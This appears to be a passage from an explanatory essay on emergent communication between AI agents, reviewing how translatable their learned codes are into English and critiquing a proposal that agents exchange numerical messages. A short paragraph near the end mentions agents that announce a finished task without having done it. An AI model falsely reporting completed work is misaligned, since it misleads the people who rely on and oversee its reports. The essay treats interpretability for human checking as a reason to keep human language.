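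The agents played a picture game with MSCOCO, a set of about 117,000 photographs with five human captions each. The sender described a photograph with six symbols from a vocabulary of 64, and the receiver had to pick it out of ten. Across four versions of the game, the nine wrong photographs were chosen at random, from nine different categories, from the same broad category as the target (such as a cow when the target was a giraffe), or from exactly the same category (another giraffe). A translation program that had already been trained on a large body of English was then trained on the agents' messages and the human captions, translating each into the other and back.

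The researchers scored each translation against the most similar of the photograph's five captions. They also used CLIP to score how well the translation matched the photograph.

| Wrong photographs | Receiver right, out of ten | Message entropy | BLEU of translations | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 80.2% | 7.79 | 6.85 | 0.183 |
| Different categories | 78.4% | 7.71 | 9.21 | 0.191 |
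| Same broad category | 77.4% | 9.27 | 6.08 | 0.176 |
| Same category | 70.5% | 6.78 | 7.41 | 0.180 |
| Untrained agents | 13.6% | 14.34 | 0.071 | 0.151 |

The same program scored 5.65 BLEU on Chinese captions, so the agents' codes look about as translatable as Chinese. But that similarity reflects the program's limits as much as the codes themselves. It learned from only about 30,000 Chinese captions, and it translated a caption about two zebras strolling on grassland as "A herd of elephants walking across a lush green field." Real captions score 0.29 with CLIP, so the best translations closed a little under a third of the gap between untrained agents and people.

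The entropy column suggests what happened to the rest. If the values are in bits, as their size implies, an entropy of 6.78 is that of a code with about 110 equally common messages, too few to describe photographs in as much detail as ten-word captions do. The receiver didn't need that much detail, since choosing among ten options takes only 3.3 bits. In one published example, a message made almost entirely of one repeated symbol is translated as "Two men are playing a video game together", which matches the human caption word for word. The translator probably supplies much of such a sentence from its knowledge of captions. Levy and colleagues chose the published examples from the 1,000 translations with the highest BLEU scores, and they acknowledge that the translator invents details, such as a computer mouse next to a laptop.

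Translation from English into the code worked better, with BLEU scores between 14.55 and 39.31. We would expect this from a code with few categories, because many captions share one message, which can't be translated back into a particular caption. Repeated symbols also make a message easier to match, so scores in the two directions aren't strictly comparable.

A separate test compared the agents' groups with human ones, using photographs with a single labelled object. For 67% of messages, more than half of the photographs belonged to the same one of 12 broad human categories, and for 23%, more than nine tenths did. The agents' groups therefore partly match human ones. This is weak evidence for the natural abstraction hypothesis, because both agents saw the photographs through a network already trained on ImageNet, whose images people had sorted into categories. Levy and colleagues list the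 shared pretrained vision network as a limitation.

In the game with the most similar photographs, the agents used 56% of their vocabulary, the smallest share in any of the games. Levy and colleagues suspect that the agents had turned to features such as camera angle, background and object size. People have words for these features but rarely mention them in captions, so a translator trained on captions would probably mistranslate messages about them.

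Levy and colleagues found that the photographs whose messages translated well differed between training runs, and concluded that each run had its own code. The paper doesn't draw out what this implies about labels and categories. If the codes had differed only in their labels, the same photographs should have translated well in every run, so either the runs grouped photographs differently or the translator was so noisy that its successes were largely luck. Training the translator twice on the same code would have helped to distinguish these explanations, but the paper reports no such test.

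In *Learning Translations*, Cope and McBurney describe a setting where an agent may mostly need to learn new labels. The agent has to join a community whose code it doesn't know, using only a record of the community's past interactions. It first learns its own code in self-play. For each recorded message, the program then works out what the agent would have said in the speaker's place, and trains a translator on these pairs. They report that this worked better than direct imitation when the record was short, and that an agent learned to cooperate with a human this way. In their games, each agent can see its partner's goal but not its own, so any useful code has to describe where the goals are. Because the game fixes these categories, it makes sense that a short record was enough to learn the labels.

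### Is English worth keeping between agents?

Some researchers doubt that agents should talk to each other in human language at all. Zhou, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Why do AI agents communicate in human language?*, argue that language models compute with long lists of numbers, and that turning an internal state *h* into a sentence *f*(*h*) throws information away, because many states lead to the same sentence. The receiver can reconstruct only an approximation, and the errors add up over a conversation:

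$$L = \sum_{t} \mathbb{E}\big[\,\|h_t - \hat{h}_t\|^2\,\big]$$

Here *ĥ* is the state that the receiver recovers from the message. The paper recommends new models that would let agents exchange structured numerical messages directly. On this view, moving away from English could be an improvement, although the paper treats semantic drift as one of the faults of natural language.

The scores for colours give the position some support, since agents with their own code were right every time, while listeners to English were right 83% of the time. But Zhou and colleagues report no experiment, and their formula doesn't establish the conclusion. It counts every difference between the two states as a loss, whether or not the receiver needs the information. In the fridge game, a receiver that hears "food" gets only one of the two bits needed to identify the object and still acts perfectly. The sum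 also grows with every imperfect message, so its growth doesn't show that later messages are worse than earlier ones.

Much of the evidence they cite concerns agents that announce a finished task without having done it, or that repeat themselves in loops. These are real failures in systems that use English, but no comparison shows that the same agents would avoid them by exchanging numbers. An agent could send a false report in English or in numbers. The paper also says that semantic drift and related problems become more pronounced with several roles and complex tasks. One of its references for this is *Multitasking Inhibits Semantic Drift*, in which Jacob and colleagues found that adding tasks reduced drift.

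Agents that exchange numerical messages would still need shared conventions. Cope and McBurney point out that any permutation of a learned code is equally likely to appear in another training run, so agents from different developers would need a translator or a common standard. Agents pretrained on human text already have a common standard in English. Zhou and colleagues concede that human language is easier for people to interpret and debug, and they propose keeping it for communication with people alongside the numerical channel. People would still need a translator to check what the agents tell each other.
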